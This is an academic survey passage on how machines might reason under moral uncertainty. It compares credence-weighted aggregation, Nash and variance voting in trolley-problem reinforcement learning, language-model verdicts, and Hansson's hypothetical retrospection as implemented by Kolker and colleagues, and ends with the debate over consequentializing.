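Supporters of combining theories argue that a machine should not rely on one theory when people disagree so widely. *Towards Theory-based Moral AI* (2023), which proposes aggregating models built on different ethical theories, cites Kyle Bogosian's argument that any single theory is statistically unlikely to be the right one. This is a reason to hedge, but it doesn't determine how much credence to give each theory. Ecoffet and Lehman suggest using the system designer's beliefs or a survey of the people affected. Szabo and Modgil treat credences mainly as the shares of a population that support each theory, although a theory's popularity is different from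 the probability that it is true.

The numbers for t(a) are a bigger problem. Suppose the doctor in the medical case has equal credence in act utilitarianism and the least-bad-consequence principle. For act utilitarianism, we can use the totals for helpfulness, which are −5 for Alpha, 5 for Beta and 20 for Gamma. For the other principle, we can use the weight of each treatment's worst consequence, its deaths, which gives −20, −25 and −30. The expected values are −12.5, −10 and −5, so the doctor should choose Gamma.

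Suppose each death scores −10 instead of −1 under the least-bad-consequence principle. The principle still ranks the treatments in the same order, with the same proportions between the gaps. But the expected values become −102.5, −122.5 and −140, and Alpha becomes the best option. Neither principle determines which scale is correct.

Ecoffet and Lehman found the same effect in a simulated trolley case. Their utilitarian score is minus the number of people harmed. Their deontological score is zero for doing nothing, while throwing the switch scores −1 in one version and −10 in another. With five people on the main track, their formula recommends throwing the switch if the credence in utilitarianism is above 20 per cent in the first version and above about 71 per cent in the second.

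They also mention the more optimistic view that a common scale exists but is hard to find. Researchers could ask people for scores directly, or infer a scale from the actions people recommend when unsure which theory is right. An inferred scale would reflect how those people trade theories off against each other, but other people might do so differently.

### Verdicts without numbers

The problem is worse when a module returns only "permissible" or "impermissible". Kolker, Dennis and colleagues (2023) make this criticism of Ecoffet and Lehman's voting approach in *Uncertain Machine Ethical Decisions Using Hypothetical Retrospection*. They point out that utilitarian theories return scores, while deontological theories tend to return one of these two verdicts.

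The medical case shows why the two can't simply be added. Suppose the doctor has equal credence in act utilitarianism and double effect, which permits only Beta. A programmer could score a permissible action as 0 and an impermissible one as −k. Beta's expected value is then 2.5 and Gamma's is 10 − k/2, so Gamma scores higher only if k is below 15. The double effect module provides no value for k. It can determine that Gamma uses deaths as a means, but not how many additional cures would make up for that, and many defenders of the principle would say that no number would.

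For theories that only rank options, MacAskill proposed the Borda count, which scores an option by its position in the ranking. These scores depend on how many options there are. A verdict of permissible or impermissible is also a very coarse ranking, which treats a white lie and a murder alike if both are impermissible.

Some philosophers think that any ethical theory can be rewritten as a theory about maximising something. If so, every module could in principle supply a score. *Integrating Reason-Based Moral Decision-Making in the Reinforcement Learning Architecture* (2025) calls this view highly contested and criticises machine ethics projects that assume a consequentialist framework by treating morality as a reward. *Toward Virtuous Reinforcement Learning* (2025) says that a single reward can hide the trade-offs between ethical aims, and recommends keeping the aims separate. The designer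 still has to decide how to trade them off against each other.

*Expected Moral Shortfall for Ethical Competence in Decision-making Models* (2026) describes another model, in which features associated with the main schools of ethics can be turned into numbers, kept separate at first and then weighted. Users can adjust the weights to reflect a particular philosophy. This gives the owner a finer choice than Genet does, but the owner has to know what a given weight means.

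### Extreme stakes

Even with an agreed scale, a theory given little credence can control the decision if its numbers are large enough. Suppose the doctor has 99 per cent credence in act utilitarianism and 1 per cent in a theory that assigns −10,000 to any treatment that takes organs from patients it has killed, and zero to the others. Act utilitarianism favours Gamma over Beta by 15 points, or 14.85 after weighting. The second theory subtracts 100 points from Gamma after weighting, so Beta wins.

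Szabo and Modgil call an outcome *fanatical* if a theory with low credence has an outsized effect on it. *Moral Uncertainty and the Problem of Fanaticism* (2023) is an earlier paper on this problem. Absolute prohibitions make fanatical outcomes likely. In Szabo and Modgil's torture example, a theory that bans torture absolutely may assign it a penalty ten times as large as a consequentialist would. If a modeller represents the ban as minus infinity, any credence above zero in that theory rules out the act. If there are only two options and two theories absolutely forbid different ones, both options score minus infinity and the formula cannot choose between them.

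A cap on the scores would prevent this, but it would also make the machine ignore real differences above the cap. A disaster that kills a thousand people could then get the same score as one that kills a million.

### Credences that change with the action

Szabo and Modgil propose adjusting the credence in each theory to the circumstances. In their example, a small firefighting robot in a burning hospital can save either an unconscious patient or a store of insulin, which is scarce because the country is under a military blockade. With little time to compute, the robot predicts that the blockade will last and that losing the insulin would lead to many deaths. A fuller analysis would have shown that the blockade will probably end soon. Szabo and Modgil therefore reduce the credence in utilitarianism when the robot evaluates saving the insulin, but not when it evaluates saving the patient.

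However, the robot's problem is an unreliable forecast, which is not a reason to doubt utilitarianism. A utilitarian could account for this by assigning a lower probability to the deaths the insulin would prevent.

Adjusting credences action by action can also make the machine choose one action even though every theory ranks another higher, as Szabo and Modgil prove for a broad class of aggregation rules. Suppose utilitarianism gives action A 100 points and action B 90, while deontology gives them 10 and 5, so both theories rank A higher. If the credences in utilitarianism and deontology are 0.1 and 0.9 for A, but 0.5 each for B, then A's credence-weighted score is 19 and B's is 47.5, so the machine chooses B.

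Szabo and Modgil regard this as a variant of Simpson's paradox, in which a pattern holds within every group but reverses in the combined figures because the groups have different weights. They do not think it is necessarily a flaw. But the reversal in the example above depends on where the utilitarian scale starts. Subtracting 100 from both utilitarian scores does not change the utilitarian preference, but A now scores 9 and B −2.5, so A wins. With ordinary credences, such a shift never changes the decision. Credences that vary by action therefore make the result depend on an arbitrary zero point as well as an arbitrary unit.

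### Voting in reinforcement learning

Ecoffet and Lehman looked for rules that do not need a common scale. They used reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as possible. Their agent has a separate score for each ethical theory instead of a single reward, and a fixed credence in each theory. They aim for *proportional say*, meaning that a theory's influence should depend on the agent's credence in it and not on the size of its scores.

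In *Nash voting*, a separate neural network votes on behalf of each theory. At every step, each network uses part of a limited budget to vote for or against actions. The program multiplies each network's votes by the credence in its theory and carries out the action with the highest total. The networks train against each other, and each learns to vote in the way that best serves its own theory.

*Variance voting* removes this room for tactics because the program calculates the votes directly from each theory's scores. It subtracts the average score and divides by a measure of the scores' spread, so multiplying all of a theory's scores by ten makes no difference. It then weights the results by credence and adds them up.

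Ecoffet and Lehman tested Nash voting and variance voting in small grid worlds based on the trolley problem. The number of people on the main track, whom the agent could save by throwing the switch, varied between 1 and 10. Variance voting responded to this number even when the agent faced only one trolley case. Under Nash voting, the theory with the higher credence always won a single case, however many people were on the track, because each theory's network had only one decision to vote on and used its whole budget on it. When the agent faced two cases in a row without knowing how many people the second would involve, the Nash voting networks learned to keep some of their budget for the second if little was at stake in the first.

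That success depends on measuring the spread over many situations. If the program measured it over a single choice between two options, dividing by the spread would make every theory's preference equally strong, and X would have no effect. Ecoffet and Lehman average over the situations the agent meets, so the strength of a vote in one case depends partly on which other cases the designer includes in training.

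A second experiment added a compromise. The agent can push a large man onto the track, divert the trolley towards two people, or do nothing.

| Theory | Push the man | Divert towards two people | Do nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Utilitarian score | −1 | −2 | −X |
| Deontological score | −4 | −1 | 0 |

Diverting the trolley is not the best option under either theory, but it is close to the best under both if X is large. Nash voting almost never chose it, because the top option of the theory with the higher credence won. Variance voting chose it when the credences were similar. A hand calculation for a single decision with five people on the main track shows that diverting the trolley wins whenever the credence in utilitarianism is between 25 and 75 per cent. Nash voting sometimes chose to divert the trolley if the networks had trained without knowing which theory they would face, which suggests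 that tactical voting was part of the problem.

Variance voting failed in a third experiment, in which Ecoffet and Lehman gave the agent a "doomsday" action that both theories reject, with a utilitarian score of −300 and a deontological score of −10. The agent never chose this action, but under variance voting its presence made the agent do nothing in many cases where it would otherwise have thrown the switch. Nash voting was unaffected. Variance voting divides each theory's scores by their spread, and the −300 widens the utilitarian spread so much that the difference between one death and several almost disappears. In a single decision with five people on the main track, throwing the switch requires a credence in utilitarianism of more than 50 per cent without the doomsday action and about 89 per cent with it.

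A designer could delete options that every theory rejects, but this fix fails if a theory with even a tiny credence favours doomsday. The problem can also arise with ordinary options, as it does for the doctor who is unsure between act utilitarianism and double effect. If variance voting compares only the three treatments, Gamma beats Beta when the credence in utilitarianism is above about 59 per cent. Adding the option of giving no treatment, which has a helpfulness total of zero and passes the double effect test, lowers the threshold to about 55 per cent. A doctor with a credence of 57 per cent would therefore switch from Beta to Gamma because of an option that the rule does not select.

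Ecoffet and Lehman connect these failures to a theorem by the economist Kenneth Arrow. It implies that, unless one predetermined voter always gets its way, no voting rule without an element of chance can meet both of these conditions:

- If every theory prefers one action to another, the rule does not choose the other.
- Adding an option does not make the rule switch between two existing ones.

Variance voting meets the first condition but violates the second. Ecoffet and Lehman suspect that Nash voting violates the first and meets the second, but they have no proof. Expected choiceworthiness can meet both because it assumes a common scale, an assumption the voting rules are meant to avoid.

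A machine that picks a theory at random, with probabilities equal to the credences, and obeys it will never compromise. If two theories each give 100 points to their own favourite option, zero to the other's favourite and 99 to a third option, the machine never selects the third. Repeating the lottery is also dangerous. If a theory with a credence of 0.1 per cent favours shutting down the internet forever, a machine that draws a theory at every step has about a 63 per cent chance of shutting it down within 1,000 steps.

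Sequences of actions cause another difficulty. In another version of the trolley case, the agent can push the large man only after lying to the guard who protects him. With a standard learning method, the agent often lied and then did not push. The method scored lying under utilitarianism as if utilitarianism would also decide the next step, but deontology outvoted it there. Lying without pushing is worse than doing nothing under deontology and no better under utilitarianism. Ecoffet and Lehman largely solved this by basing each theory's scores on what the agent would actually do next under the combined vote.

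The experiments illustrate well how each rule fails, but they provide little evidence of how often it would fail elsewhere. Ecoffet and Lehman trained each variant only once. Where training did not settle, they picked the plot they judged most representative of the stable result. Nash voting was especially unstable, and it never settled when they combined the three-way choice with two rounds.

### Language models as advocates for theories

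Language models can also supply verdicts, since they can apply a theory to a description in ordinary language. *Addressing Moral Uncertainty using Large Language Models for Ethical Decision-Making* (Dubey, Dailisan and Mahajan, 2025) combines them with reinforcement learning. An agent first learns its task and is then fine-tuned to act ethically, with a language model's assessments of actions under several theories replacing human feedback. The same ethical layer is meant to work for different tasks, so designers would not have to write new ethical scores for each one.

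A language model may not represent all theories equally well. *MoralReason* (2025) measured how closely the decisions of a small model, Qwen3-4B-Base, matched each of three theories. Before training, the model scored 0.586 for virtue ethics and 0.207 each for utilitarianism and deontology. Reinforcement learning raised the deontology score to 0.657, but training on virtue ethics brought no improvement. If one model argues for each theory in turn, a bias like this could affect all the verdicts before they are aggregated. HERA's formulas may also misrepresent a theory, but anyone can inspect them for errors.

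Letting several models discuss a case until they agree does not solve the problem of conflicting verdicts, because the discussion can itself shift their judgements. *Many LLMs Are More Utilitarian Than One* (2025) found that identical language-model agents gave more utilitarian judgements after deliberating together than they had alone. Groups of people show a similar shift, but in most of the models it seemed to arise differently. Since the agents were identical, the shift came from the discussion rather than from a utilitarian member persuading the others. A designer who uses debate to combine verdicts may therefore favour utilitarianism without intending to.

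An explicit formula at least makes the weights visible. *Probabilistic Aggregation and Targeted Embedding Optimization for Collective Moral Reasoning* (2025) merges moral scores from four or five language models and gives more weight to the models it estimates to be more reliable. That makes sense when the models are all answering the same question, because one that often differs from the rest may be making mistakes. If the same formula were applied to ethical theories, it could treat principled disagreement as error. With three variants of utilitarianism and one Kantian module, the verdicts would usually split three to one, and the formula would give the Kantian module less weight because it was outnumbered.

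## Deciding when both outcomes and theories are uncertain

A robot that is unsure which ethical theory to follow is usually also unsure what its actions will cause. Utilitarians can weight each outcome's utility by its probability, but theories built on prohibitions have no standard way to handle uncertain outcomes. If a ban covers every action that might break a rule, it forbids nearly everything, including driving, since any car journey might kill someone. If it covers only actions whose risk exceeds some limit, somebody has to choose the limit, and a limit that rises with the benefits of the action comes close to utilitarianism.

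The philosopher Sven Ove Hansson proposed hypothetical retrospection, a procedure for such decisions that doesn't assume any particular ethical theory. Kolker and colleagues turned it into a program in 2023.

### Defending a choice after the fact

The agent supposes that one possible outcome of its choice has occurred. It then checks whether it could defend the choice against the alternatives, given its present values and the information it had when it chose. It repeats this for every major outcome of every option and looks for an option it could defend in all of them.

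In Hansson's example, you can have an apple or toss a coin. Heads wins a holiday in Hawaii and tails wins nothing. If you toss the coin and lose, you get the worst outcome, but you can still defend the toss because it gave you a good chance of something far better than an apple. If you take the apple, you have no such defence for passing up the holiday, so you should toss the coin.

Hansson avoids the word "regret" for failing to find a defence of a decision, since people also regret things they could not have foreseen. Kolker and colleagues use "negative retrospection", meaning that the decision itself was flawed.

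No agent can examine every consequence of an action, so Hansson recommends searching for future developments that are probable and hard to defend. The agent should follow each one far enough to cover everything morally relevant, including any rule broken along the way. The 2023 program leaves this search to the user, who has to supply the possible outcomes.

### From outcomes to arguments

The user describes the situation with facts that are either true or false, and lists the sequences of events, called branches, that could follow each action. A branch's probability is the product of the probabilities of its events. The user can also give a probability in words, such as "probable" or "almost certain", which the program converts to a range on a scale by the intelligence analyst Sherman Kent. "Probable", for instance, means 63 to 87 per cent.

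The moral input consists of utilities and a list of forbidden states. The program then proceeds in four steps.

1. For each branch, it creates an argument that the action was acceptable, even though it led to this outcome.
2. It compares each branch with every branch of the other actions, separately for each theory. Branch x of action A attacks branch y of action B if the answer to both questions in the table below is yes.
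3. It adds up the probabilities of the branches of each action that no other branch attacks. The sum is the action's acceptability.
4. It selects an action with an acceptability of 1, which means that no branch is attacked. If there is none, it selects the action with the highest acceptability.

| Theory | Question about the outcomes | Question about foresight |
|---|---|---|
| Utilitarianism | Did x have a higher utility than y? | Did A have a higher expected utility than B? |
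| Do no harm | Did y cause harm when x did not? | Was B more likely than A to cause harm? |

(In the paper's list, the utilitarian questions are the wrong way round, but the pseudocode agrees with the version given here.)

The question about foresight lets an agent defend a choice that turned out badly through bad luck. Someone who tossed the coin and lost did worse than someone who took the apple, but the toss had better prospects, so the apple branch does not attack the branch where the toss was lost.

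The rule removes a branch from the sum after a single attack under one theory, and further attacks on that branch make no difference. Adding a second copy of a theory therefore doesn't change the result, though it could if the rule counted approvals.

### The library case

The main example is a university library with an automated search system. The night before a test, a student who has not revised starts searching for material. The system detects that all the other students borrowed the same book. Recommending the book would use those students' data without permission, and they may feel unfairly treated if they find out.

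If the system recommends the book, the student reads it with a probability of 0.6. The probability of passing is 0.7 if the student reads it and 0.3 otherwise. The other students discover the use of their data with a probability of 0.05. These three uncertain events give eight branches. For example, the probability that the student reads the book and passes while the others discover nothing is 0.6 × 0.7 × 0.95 = 0.399. If the system does not recommend the book, there are two branches, passing (0.3) and failing (0.7).

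Kolker and colleagues test five sets of moral input. The expected utilities in the next table follow from their probabilities.

| Moral input | Expected utility of recommending | Expected utility of ignoring | Acceptability of recommending | Acceptability of ignoring | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Passing +1 | 0.54 | 0.30 | 1 | 0.3 | Recommend |
| Passing +1, discovery −1 | 0.49 | 0.30 | 1 | 0.3 | Recommend |
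| Passing +1, discovery −5 | 0.29 | 0.30 | Below 1 | 1 | Ignore |
| Discovery immeasurably more important than passing | No single number | No single number | Below 1 | 1 | Ignore |
| Passing +1, misuse of data forbidden | 0.54 | 0.30 | 0 | 0.3 | Ignore |

In the first row, the four branches in which the system recommends the book and the student passes all attack the branch in which the system ignores the book and the student fails. That branch has no defence because recommending had better prospects. In the reverse case, where the student fails after a recommendation and passes without one, the better prospects of recommending block the attack.

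The first three choices are the same as those of an ordinary maximiser of expected utility. If utilitarianism is the only theory and all utilities are on one scale, no branch can successfully attack the action with the highest expected utility. Every other action has at least one branch that does worse than some branch of the best action, and so is attacked. In these cases, retrospection adds an explanation but never changes the decision. The choice between recommending and ignoring flips when the penalty for discovery passes 4.8, where the expected utilities are equal.

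The fourth row deals with goods that people cannot measure against each other. Hansson objects to expected utility partly because a holiday may be worth more than an apple without being worth any particular number of apples. Kolker and colleagues therefore let the user sort utilities into classes, and anything in a higher class outweighs everything in a lower one. If discovery belongs to the higher class, the system ignores the book, even if the risk of discovery is one in a million. Kolker and colleagues acknowledge this weakness. In the coin example, the holiday would take priority even if the chance of winning it were tiny and the alternative were a free apple every day for life.

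The two theories disagree in the last row. Utilitarianism alone favours recommending the book, as in the first row. The second theory, which could come from data protection law, bans the misuse of personal data. Recommending the book always breaks this rule and ignoring the book never does, so both branches of ignoring attack all eight branches of recommending.

| Outcome | Probability | Attack under utilitarianism? | Attack under the ban? |
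|---|---|---|---|
| Recommend, student passes | 0.54 | No | Yes |
| Recommend, student fails | 0.46 | No | Yes |
| Ignore, student passes | 0.30 | No | No |
| Ignore, student fails | 0.70 | Yes | No |

No action is free of attacks, so the system compares 0 with 0.3 and ignores the book.

### What the arguments gain over votes and scores

Unlike voting and expected choiceworthiness, hypothetical retrospection can easily combine scores with prohibitions, because it requires only two yes-or-no judgements under each theory. Nobody has to decide, for example, how many points a breach of data protection is worth. Kolker and colleagues suggest that systems such as HERA could supply the judgements for individual theories, which the program would use to build its arguments.

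Hypothetical retrospection also handles small risks better than an absolute ban does. Suppose an ambulance can save a patient who would otherwise die, but has a one in a thousand chance of killing a pedestrian on the way. A ban that counts as minus infinity in a weighted sum would rule out driving. In hypothetical retrospection, a ban on killing supports an attack only on the branch with the accident, so driving has an acceptability of 0.999. Staying has an acceptability of 0, because the patient dies and driving had a higher expected utility.

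The attacks can also serve as an explanation. Kolker and colleagues compare them to a conversation in which one person objects that the rejected option would not have broken a certain principle. The second person replies that it was more likely to break a different one, and that they would make the same choice again. The reply includes probability, which HERA's reasons leave out.

### What the attacks leave out

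Because attacks have no strength, the system in the library case would still ignore the book if passing the test were worth a million points instead of one, with the same acceptability of 0.3. It would also ignore the book if the student's life depended on it, even if breaching data protection raised the chance of survival from 30 to 54 per cent. The utilitarian module takes account of how much is at stake, but that information is lost once its result is reduced to yes or no.

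Small differences can matter too much for the same reason. Suppose reading the book is worth an extra 0.01 because the student enjoys it. A student who reads it and passes now does slightly better than one who passes without it, so the attack reaches the only safe branch of ignoring the book, and the acceptability of ignoring it falls from 0.3 to 0. If there is also a 5 per cent chance that the use of the data is lawful, recommending the book has an acceptability of 0.05, so the system recommends it. Without the extra 0.01, the system would have ignored the book, because ignoring it would still have had an acceptability of 0.3.

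In a dilemma, where no option is defensible from every outcome, Hansson himself prefers the option whose worst violation is least serious. This requires comparing the severity of violations under different theories, which the program was designed to avoid.

When the outcomes are certain, the procedure often cannot choose. In the trolley case, each option has one branch. Utilitarianism supports an attack on standing by, and a ban on killing supports an attack on throwing the switch, so both options have an acceptability of 0. The library system reaches a decision only because the student might pass without help.

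The printed algorithm also departs from the rule in the text. If one theory supports an attack from x on y and the other supports an attack from y on x, the algorithm records neither. In the library case, this would raise the acceptability of ignoring the book from 0.3 to 1 without affecting the choice. It does affect the choice in the coin example if a user adds a rule against gambling, a possibility Kolker and colleagues mention. Under the rule in the text, the holiday branch then attacks the apple, the apple attacks both coin branches, and the options tie at 0. Under the algorithm, the attacks between the apple and the holiday cancel out, so only the losing toss remains under attack and the apple wins by 1 to 0.5.

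Kolker and colleagues call their way of combining theories fairly simple and warn that incompatible theories may lead to "worst of both worlds" solutions. They also leave open how to judge a harm that the agent compensates for before the end of a branch.

### Plans with uncertain steps

The library system makes one decision. If an agent has to make several, the number of branches grows quickly. Three uncertain events with two possible results each give eight branches, and twenty give more than a million. In 2023, it was an open question whether the procedure would remain practical for planning.

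Kolker, Dennis and colleagues (2025) address this question in *Uncertain Machine Ethics Planning*, starting from the Markov decision process, a standard model for acting step by step under uncertainty. It consists of states, the actions available in each state, and the probability that an action leads from one state to another. These probabilities depend only on the present state and the action. The solution is a policy, which specifies what to do in each state the agent might reach.

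An ordinary Markov decision process has a single measure of reward or cost, while a *multi-moral Markov decision process* allows for several moral theories, each with its own representation of what matters in the situation. In a related model, the *multi-moral stochastic shortest path problem*, the agent also has a morally neutral goal that it should reach at the lowest cost. For example, a delivery robot should take a route that is both short and ethical. The plan checks from Freiburg also covered sequences of actions, but each plan could unfold in only one way.

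Kolker and colleagues find a policy by adapting an existing search algorithm, Multi-Objective AO*. The original AO* builds a policy piece by piece, using estimates of what the unexplored parts can offer so that it does not have to work through all of them. The multi-objective version keeps several candidates when none is best by every measure. This suits a problem with several theories, since a policy that looks poor under one theory may be the best under another. Kolker and colleagues use hypothetical retrospection to compare policies ethically.

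The 2025 version also lets the user rank the theories by number, with lower numbers taking priority. Two theories may share a number, so the ordering is weakly lexicographic. A higher-ranked theory can block an attack that a lower-ranked theory supports.

### Stealing insulin

The test case, which comes from earlier work in machine ethics, is whether to steal insulin for someone who needs it. In the simplest version, the person will certainly live if the agent steals the insulin and certainly die if it doesn't, so the decision depends only on how the ethical theories are ranked. If utilitarianism and a ban on stealing have the same rank, each supports an attack on a different option and the agent has no basis for choosing. If utilitarianism ranks higher, the agent steals the insulin, and if the ban ranks higher, the agent lets the person die.

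Uncertainty makes the case harder. Suppose a neighbour has insulin, and there is a 60 per cent chance that she is at home and will give some away. The ambulance has a 50 per cent chance of arriving in time. Consider three policies:

- **Take it at once.** The person survives, but the agent certainly steals.
- **Ask, then take.** The person survives, and the agent steals with a probability of 0.4.
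- **Ask, then wait.** The agent never steals, but the person dies with a probability of 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2.

Judging whole policies, rather than only first steps, lets the agent distinguish the last two policies, which both begin by asking. If the theories have equal rank and the agent applies the 2023 selection rule, taking the insulin at once has an acceptability of 0, because asking first makes a theft less likely. Asking and then taking has an acceptability of 0.6, because the ban supports an attack on the branch with the theft. Asking and then waiting has the highest acceptability, 0.8, because utilitarianism supports an attack only on the branch in which the person dies, so the agent chooses that policy.

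The agent would also wait if the ambulance had only a 1 per cent chance of arriving in time, because the acceptability of waiting would be 0.604, still above 0.6. The rule compares the probability of a death with the probability of a theft as if the two were equally bad, a comparison most people would reject. An obvious response is to rank utilitarianism above the ban on stealing, but that ranking would also apply to every other case, including those in which the theft is serious and the benefit small.

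A user can treat two theories as equal or give one priority, but can't specify that one matters somewhat more. A weighted sum can represent such intermediate positions, but it requires the theories' evaluations to share a common scale.

### What the user still has to supply

The procedure's result depends on which theories it includes. Under the 2023 rule, a new theory can add attacks but not remove them, so it can lower an action's acceptability but never raise it. If the library's designers left out the ban on misusing data, the system would recommend the book. If they added a duty to help students in difficulty, the acceptability of ignoring the book could fall from 0.3 to 0, tying with that of recommending it.

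The ranking of the theories also comes from outside. Hansson's procedure uses its theories as a source of arguments and does not determine which should prevail. A designer could survey the people affected or follow the law, but choosing either would be a separate moral decision.

The probabilities can matter as much as the theories. With a penalty of −5 for discovery, the library system ignores the book because recommending it has an expected utility of 0.29, compared with 0.30 for ignoring it. If the chance of discovery were 4 per cent instead of 5, the figure for recommending would rise to 0.34 and the choice would reverse. Few designers could estimate such a risk to within one percentage point. Kolker and colleagues note that the 2023 version cannot represent uncertainty about the utilities themselves, such as how much passing the test means to a particular student.

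Keeping probabilities separate from theories is still useful, because someone who disagrees with a decision can check whether the forecast or the ranking led to it.

Kolker and colleagues do not appear to have published a further extension since the 2025 paper, but others are working on related problems. *Acceptable risk under moral uncertainty* (Van de Poel, 2025) examines the combination of risk and moral uncertainty philosophically. *MoralityGym* (2026) is a benchmark for agents that make sequences of decisions under a hierarchy of moral norms. Such a benchmark can test whether an agent follows its given hierarchy, but not whether that hierarchy is the right one.

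## Whether using several theories avoids choosing one

Voting, expected choiceworthiness and hypothetical retrospection can all depend on choices that do not come from the ethical theories, such as a ranking or a set of credences. Supporters of multi-theory reasoners can reply that this is a problem only for machines that have to decide. They may say that the reasoner is neutral because people can use it without taking a view on which theory is right.

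The strongest form of the claim is that a toolkit such as HERA compares theories without favoring any and leaves people to choose among them. When the theories agree, a machine can act without anyone choosing one. For instance, HERA's three principles from 2017 all permit throwing the switch in the trolley case.

Dietrich and List (2017), in *What Matters and How it Matters*, cite Derek Parfit's argument that his preferred versions of consequentialism, Kantianism and contractualism recommend essentially the same actions. Contractualism holds that an act is wrong if people could reasonably reject any principle that allowed it. If Parfit is right, many conflicts between modules might disappear once programmers encoded better versions of the theories.

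### Which theories get a module

Neither HERA nor the Paris framework has a module for virtue ethics, care ethics, contractualism or any non-Western tradition. Ganascia's 2007 program is Aristotelian but ignores character. *Estimating Weights of Reasons Using Metaheuristics* (Alcaraz, Knoks and Streit, 2024) lists Confucianism, the African tradition of Ubuntu and various indigenous ethics alongside utilitarianism and deontology. If every row of HERA's table shows the same verdict, the user learns only that the theories someone programmed agree.

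Designers have no agreed list of moral theories to copy. Textbooks usually sort these theories into deontology, consequentialism and virtue ethics, as if each belonged to exactly one group. Portmore, in *Deontology Is Compatible with Act-Consequentialism*, finds this division deeply problematic.

A defender can answer that the list is open. HERA's model checker accepts new formulas, so anyone who misses a theory can add it. This works for a theory that needs only the information already in the model, but many need more:

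- **Contractualism.** A simple version finds the strongest complaint any one person could make against each option, and permits the option for which that complaint is weakest. HERA's utility model has amounts but no persons, and its Kantian model has persons but no amounts, so neither records who loses how much.
- **Confucian ethics** gives special weight to family roles. If the person on the sidetrack were the bystander's father, the modeller could assign a larger negative number to his death. But the utilitarian module would then count him for more as well, which most utilitarians would reject.
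- **Care ethics** starts from relationships between people who depend on each other. A care ethicist would ask who else looks after Mr Smith and whether he trusts them, and HERA's model of the robot's lie contains neither fact.
- **Virtue ethics** asks what an act shows about a person's character. HERA records what an agent intends by one act, but a kind person and a calculating one may intend the same thing.

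Adding a theory can therefore mean rebuilding the model and writing new descriptions of every case.

An open list also needs a test for which theories to admit. Rautenbach and Keet included egoism, and a programmer could just as easily encode a racist code of conduct. Excluding the racist code requires a moral judgement, though a far less controversial one than choosing between Kant and Bentham. The list therefore can't be neutral among all possible theories, but it can be acceptable to most of its users.

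### Which version of each theory

Even with a short list of theories, someone has to choose a version of each. McElwee (2020), in *The Ambitions of Consequentialism*, points out that consequentialism leaves open whether to evaluate acts, rules, motives or character traits, which parts of an outcome make it good, and which distribution of those parts is best. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Consequentializing*, ranking outcomes by their overall goodness gives one version of the theory, while ranking them by their goodness for the agent, or for everyone except the agent, gives others.

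The choice can change a verdict even when the facts and values stay the same. Kim, Hooker and Donaldson (2021) add up everyone's utility in *Taking Principles Seriously*, but mention that one could instead give priority to the worst off. One way is to compare the worst-off person under each option, then the second worst-off, and so on until the options differ.

In the Paris group's medical case, the worst-off patients are those who die. Alpha kills 20 patients, Beta 25 and Gamma 30. A version of consequentialism that compares outcomes starting with the worst-off patient picks Alpha, because the 21st worst-off patient survives only under Alpha. A version that adds up the same outcomes picks Gamma. Both treat all patients equally, and a programmer could present either as the consequentialist module. Kant's ends principle raises the same difficulty, since HERA's two readings of "means" give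 opposite verdicts on pulling the lever.

One response is to include every version of each theory as a separate module. This makes comparison easier, because users can see whether they disagree about which theory is right or only about how to interpret one. But the table soon becomes too long to read. If just the three questions above had three answers each, consequentialism alone would need 27 modules. Someone would have to shorten the table, and a user who saw one row labelled "utilitarian" would not know which versions were left out.

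Parfit's argument that ethical theories converge does not avoid choosing between them either, since it concerns the versions he favours. HERA's principles give different verdicts on whether the care robot may lie to Mr Smith. A programmer could replace them with versions that give the same verdict, but would first have to decide which theory's verdict to revise.

### What the shared model has already decided

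Before any module runs, the modeller decides which events count as consequences, which of them are bad, what the agent intends and what causes what. Some of these decisions are moral. HERA's double effect module permits the crew to throw the big man out of the boat partly because the modeller left his death out of the crew's intentions.

The concept of harm shows how hard it is to keep such decisions out of the model. Suppose a patient has pain and a fever, and a robot can bring drugs for both, bring only the fever drug, or do nothing. Whether bringing only the fever drug harms the patient depends on which alternative it is compared with. It does no harm compared with doing nothing, but it leaves the patient worse off than bringing both drugs would, because the pain goes untreated.

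Philosophers disagree about how to handle such comparisons. In *Harm, Context, Blame, and Significance*, Norcross (2025) defends contextualism, the view that context determines the relevant alternative. If a doctor had ordered both drugs, for example, the relevant alternative might be bringing both. Walter Sinnott-Armstrong prefers contrastivism, the view that one has to name the alternative, as in "harmed by bringing one drug rather than two". Norcross thinks the two positions are quite close.

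HERA's but-for test allows neither approach. It sets the chosen action to false and leaves the other actions false, so it always compares bringing the fever drug with bringing nothing. The pain continues in both cases, so the do-no-harm principle permits bringing the fever drug alone, whatever the doctor ordered.

A defender can point out that comparing theories requires a common description of the case, which Ganascia's 2007 programs about lying only partly shared. Users can also inspect the modeller's decisions, change any they doubt, and run the modules again. The Paris framework even lets them replace the rules of causation.

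This reply succeeds as a defence of the method, but it does not show that the model is neutral, since rerunning the model with a different definition of harm replaces one moral assumption with another. Rerunning it also helps only users who notice the assumption. Juno's developers wrote the smart-home model themselves and still did not foresee that it would keep residents inside during a fire.

### Whether all moral theories fit one format

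The problem would be smaller if one format could express every moral theory, because designers could then build their models around it without favouring any theory. Philosophers have debated one such proposal, called "consequentializing".

To consequentialize a theory is to rank options or outcomes so that the acts the theory permits are always the highest-ranked ones available. For example, if a theory forbids killing one person to save five, we can reproduce this verdict by ranking an outcome in which the agent kills below one in which the agent lets five people die. The resulting theory has the structure of consequentialism but forbids the same acts as the original.

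Jamie Dreier and Douglas Portmore argue that every plausible theory has such a counterpart, while Campbell Brown argues that some theories do not. Dietrich and List side with Brown, using Amartya Sen's example of a dinner party where it is greedy to take the biggest piece of cake.

- If there is a big, a medium and a small piece, you may take the medium or the small one.
- If there is only a medium and a small piece, you may take only the small one.

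In the first case, you may take the medium piece, so it must rank at least as high as the small one. In the second case, it must rank lower. No single ranking of the pieces can meet both requirements. One could describe the options more fully, so that "the medium piece when a big one is available" and "the medium piece when it is the biggest" are different options. But if every option includes its whole context, no option appears in two contexts. One can then build a ranking to fit any set of verdicts, so the ranking explains nothing.

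Among other critics of consequentializing, Hurley argues in *The Consequentializing Argument Against...Consequentializing?* (2022) that the strategy fails even for Kantian ethics and Aristotelian virtue ethics. Muñoz argues in *The Rejection of Consequentializing* (2020) that consequentializing undermines the appeal of consequentialism. In Muñoz's view, that appeal comes from judging actions by their outcomes, which leaves no room for a distinction between killing and letting die. A consequentializer who ranks killing as worse brings the distinction back. *Consequentializing and Its Consequences* treats whether one should consequentialize a theory as a further and more important question than whether one can.

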